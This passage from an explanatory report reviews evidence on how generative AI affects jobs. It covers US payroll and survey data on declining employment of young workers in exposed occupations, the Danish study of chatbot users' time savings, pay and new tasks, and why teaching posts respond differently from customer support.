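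The size of the decline also depends on the data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and 13.2 points in the ADP records. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 21 and 23 points, so the evidence for a decline is stronger in the industries where financial analysts work. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. A change in how the survey counts immigrants explains some of this.

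*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a large gap in another national survey, but mostly because employment grew for other workers. The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly fell.

AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the decline, and probably of a larger part since 2024, but these records can't establish how much. ADP doesn't identify the firms, so the researchers can't check whether those hiring fewer young people are the ones using AI. They compared states as a rough substitute. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least where people use it least. But states with heavy AI use probably also have more technology companies and more remote work, which could also explain the difference.

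### What happened to AI users in Denmark

Denmark has the data that the American study lacks. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and late 2024, with about 25,000 responses each time. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The occupations include customer support, teaching and financial advising, which is related to financial analysis but involves more contact with customers.

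These are the figures for people who had used AI chatbots at work, with each occupation's share of young workers for comparison:

| | Support workers | Financial advisers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who saved any time | 72% | 77% | 64% |
| Average share of working time saved | 3.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Users who reported better quality | 57% | 55% | 32% |
| All workers who were aged 22–25 in 2022 | 24% | 5% | 6% |

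In a 40-hour week, the savings come to 72 minutes for support workers, 46 for financial advisers and 17 for teachers. The teachers' figure is much lower than the 49 minutes in the trial of Aila, but it includes people who had tried a chatbot only a few times. All these savings are the workers' own estimates.

Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences to compare users with non-users before and after November 2022. Users earned 9% more than non-users if their employer encouraged them to use chatbots and 4% more if it didn't, but they already earned more before chatbots existed. Since then, their pay and hours haven't changed relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved over an hour a day, saw no change. Users across the 11 occupations saved about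 3% of their time on average, so workers don't seem to have received the full value of that time as pay.

Most of the saved time went into other work. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on different tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with roughly 17% of those whose employers encouraged its use, provided a chatbot or offered training. About a third of these new tasks were checking AI output or making sure that people followed the rules.

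Teachers' new tasks included planning lessons with AI, changing exams and assignments that pupils could now complete with a chatbot, and detecting homework written by AI. AI also created extra work for 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot, mostly because their pupils used AI. A survey of time savings that covers only users would miss this extra work.

The March 2026 version of the study, earlier titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports one change in the official records. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved had grown 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers', but they were too few to raise the average. AI may have helped them get these jobs, or people in an unfamiliar job may find a chatbot more useful.

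### Did the workplaces that encouraged AI hire fewer young people?

Danish records also show falling employment among people aged 22 to 25 in several of the 11 occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard include customer support among these in their main text, but their appendix lists financial advisers instead, and neither list includes teaching.

The study found the same trends at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at those that didn't. Where workplaces encouraged them, this could have lowered young workers' share of employment by at most a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces did so, so encouragement could explain a fall of at most 0.14 points across the 11 occupations together (0.43 × 0.33). The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so at least three quarters of it came from causes other than encouragement.

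That calculation covers only the effect of employers encouraging chatbot use. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one, so the comparison is between workplaces with more AI use and workplaces with less. An employer might also stop recruiting because it expects AI to do the work later, which wouldn't show up as a difference between the two groups. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline. They argue that wider effects must be small, partly because almost no one they surveyed thought AI had changed their earnings, but the survey didn't include people who never got a job.

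By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that American firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior workers, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They used résumés and job advertisements, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for generative AI skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, mainly for junior positions.

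Differences in how researchers identify adopters may explain much of the disagreement. A firm that recruits AI specialists is probably rebuilding some of its work around AI, while a Danish employer counts as an adopter if it encourages staff to use a chatbot. Encouraging staff is closer to augmentation, and the American declines are concentrated where people use AI for automation. A company whose AI agent answers customers might not encourage its remaining support workers to use chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard would then wrongly count it as a non-adopter. They doubt, however, that job advertisements are a good measure of who uses AI.

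Job advertisements are also a poor measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to advertise more jobs with less intention of filling them. This is a reason for caution about the consultancy PwC's 2026 claim, based on its reading of job advertisements, that "seniorised" entry-level roles are growing.

The studies also cover different people and periods. A support worker who keeps their job and pay appears in the Danish results as no effect, even if their employer now hires fewer people than it once would have. The Danish workplace data do include hiring, so this explains the results for workers but not those for workplaces. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before most companies had AI agents, and the American gap has widened since then. Humlum and Vestergaard could test the most plausible explanation directly by extending their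 records to 2026 and asking employers whether AI answers customers without a person.

### Why teaching should respond differently

A support department that saves time can usually manage with fewer people, because each customer goes to whichever worker is free. Schools can't pool their teachers' time so easily. If AI saves each class teacher in a school with 20 classes 49 minutes of planning a week, the school gains about 16 hours, but they are spread over 20 people's evenings, and each class still needs its own teacher.

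The number of teaching posts depends mainly on pupil numbers, class size limits and the school's budget. If the school above loses 30 pupils, it may close a class and cut a post even if it has bought no AI. Researchers studying young teachers' jobs would therefore have to adjust for pupil numbers and budgets before attributing a decline to AI. A government could use AI to justify larger classes, but that would be a public decision, unlike a company's decision not to replace support workers who leave.

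In October 2022, Denmark had about 84,000 teachers in the occupation that Humlum and Vestergaard studied, compared with fewer than 7,000 support workers. In their survey sample, 79% of teachers worked in the public sector. Nearly all of those under a collective agreement had their pay set centrally, so a teacher who became more productive with AI would have little chance of negotiating a rise. The lack of any effect on teachers' pay is therefore unsurprising.

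Teachers also need a qualification that takes years to earn. AI seems to have helped some Danes move into IT support, where they could choose their own tools and needed no formal credentials, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no such movement into teaching. Licensing also protects current teachers, because a school can't replace a qualified teacher with a cheaper beginner who has a good chatbot.

The American payroll study offers little direct evidence on teachers. Most schoolteachers are in the middle fifth for exposure, so the 19% comparison includes them in the less exposed group, with nurses, waiters and cleaners.
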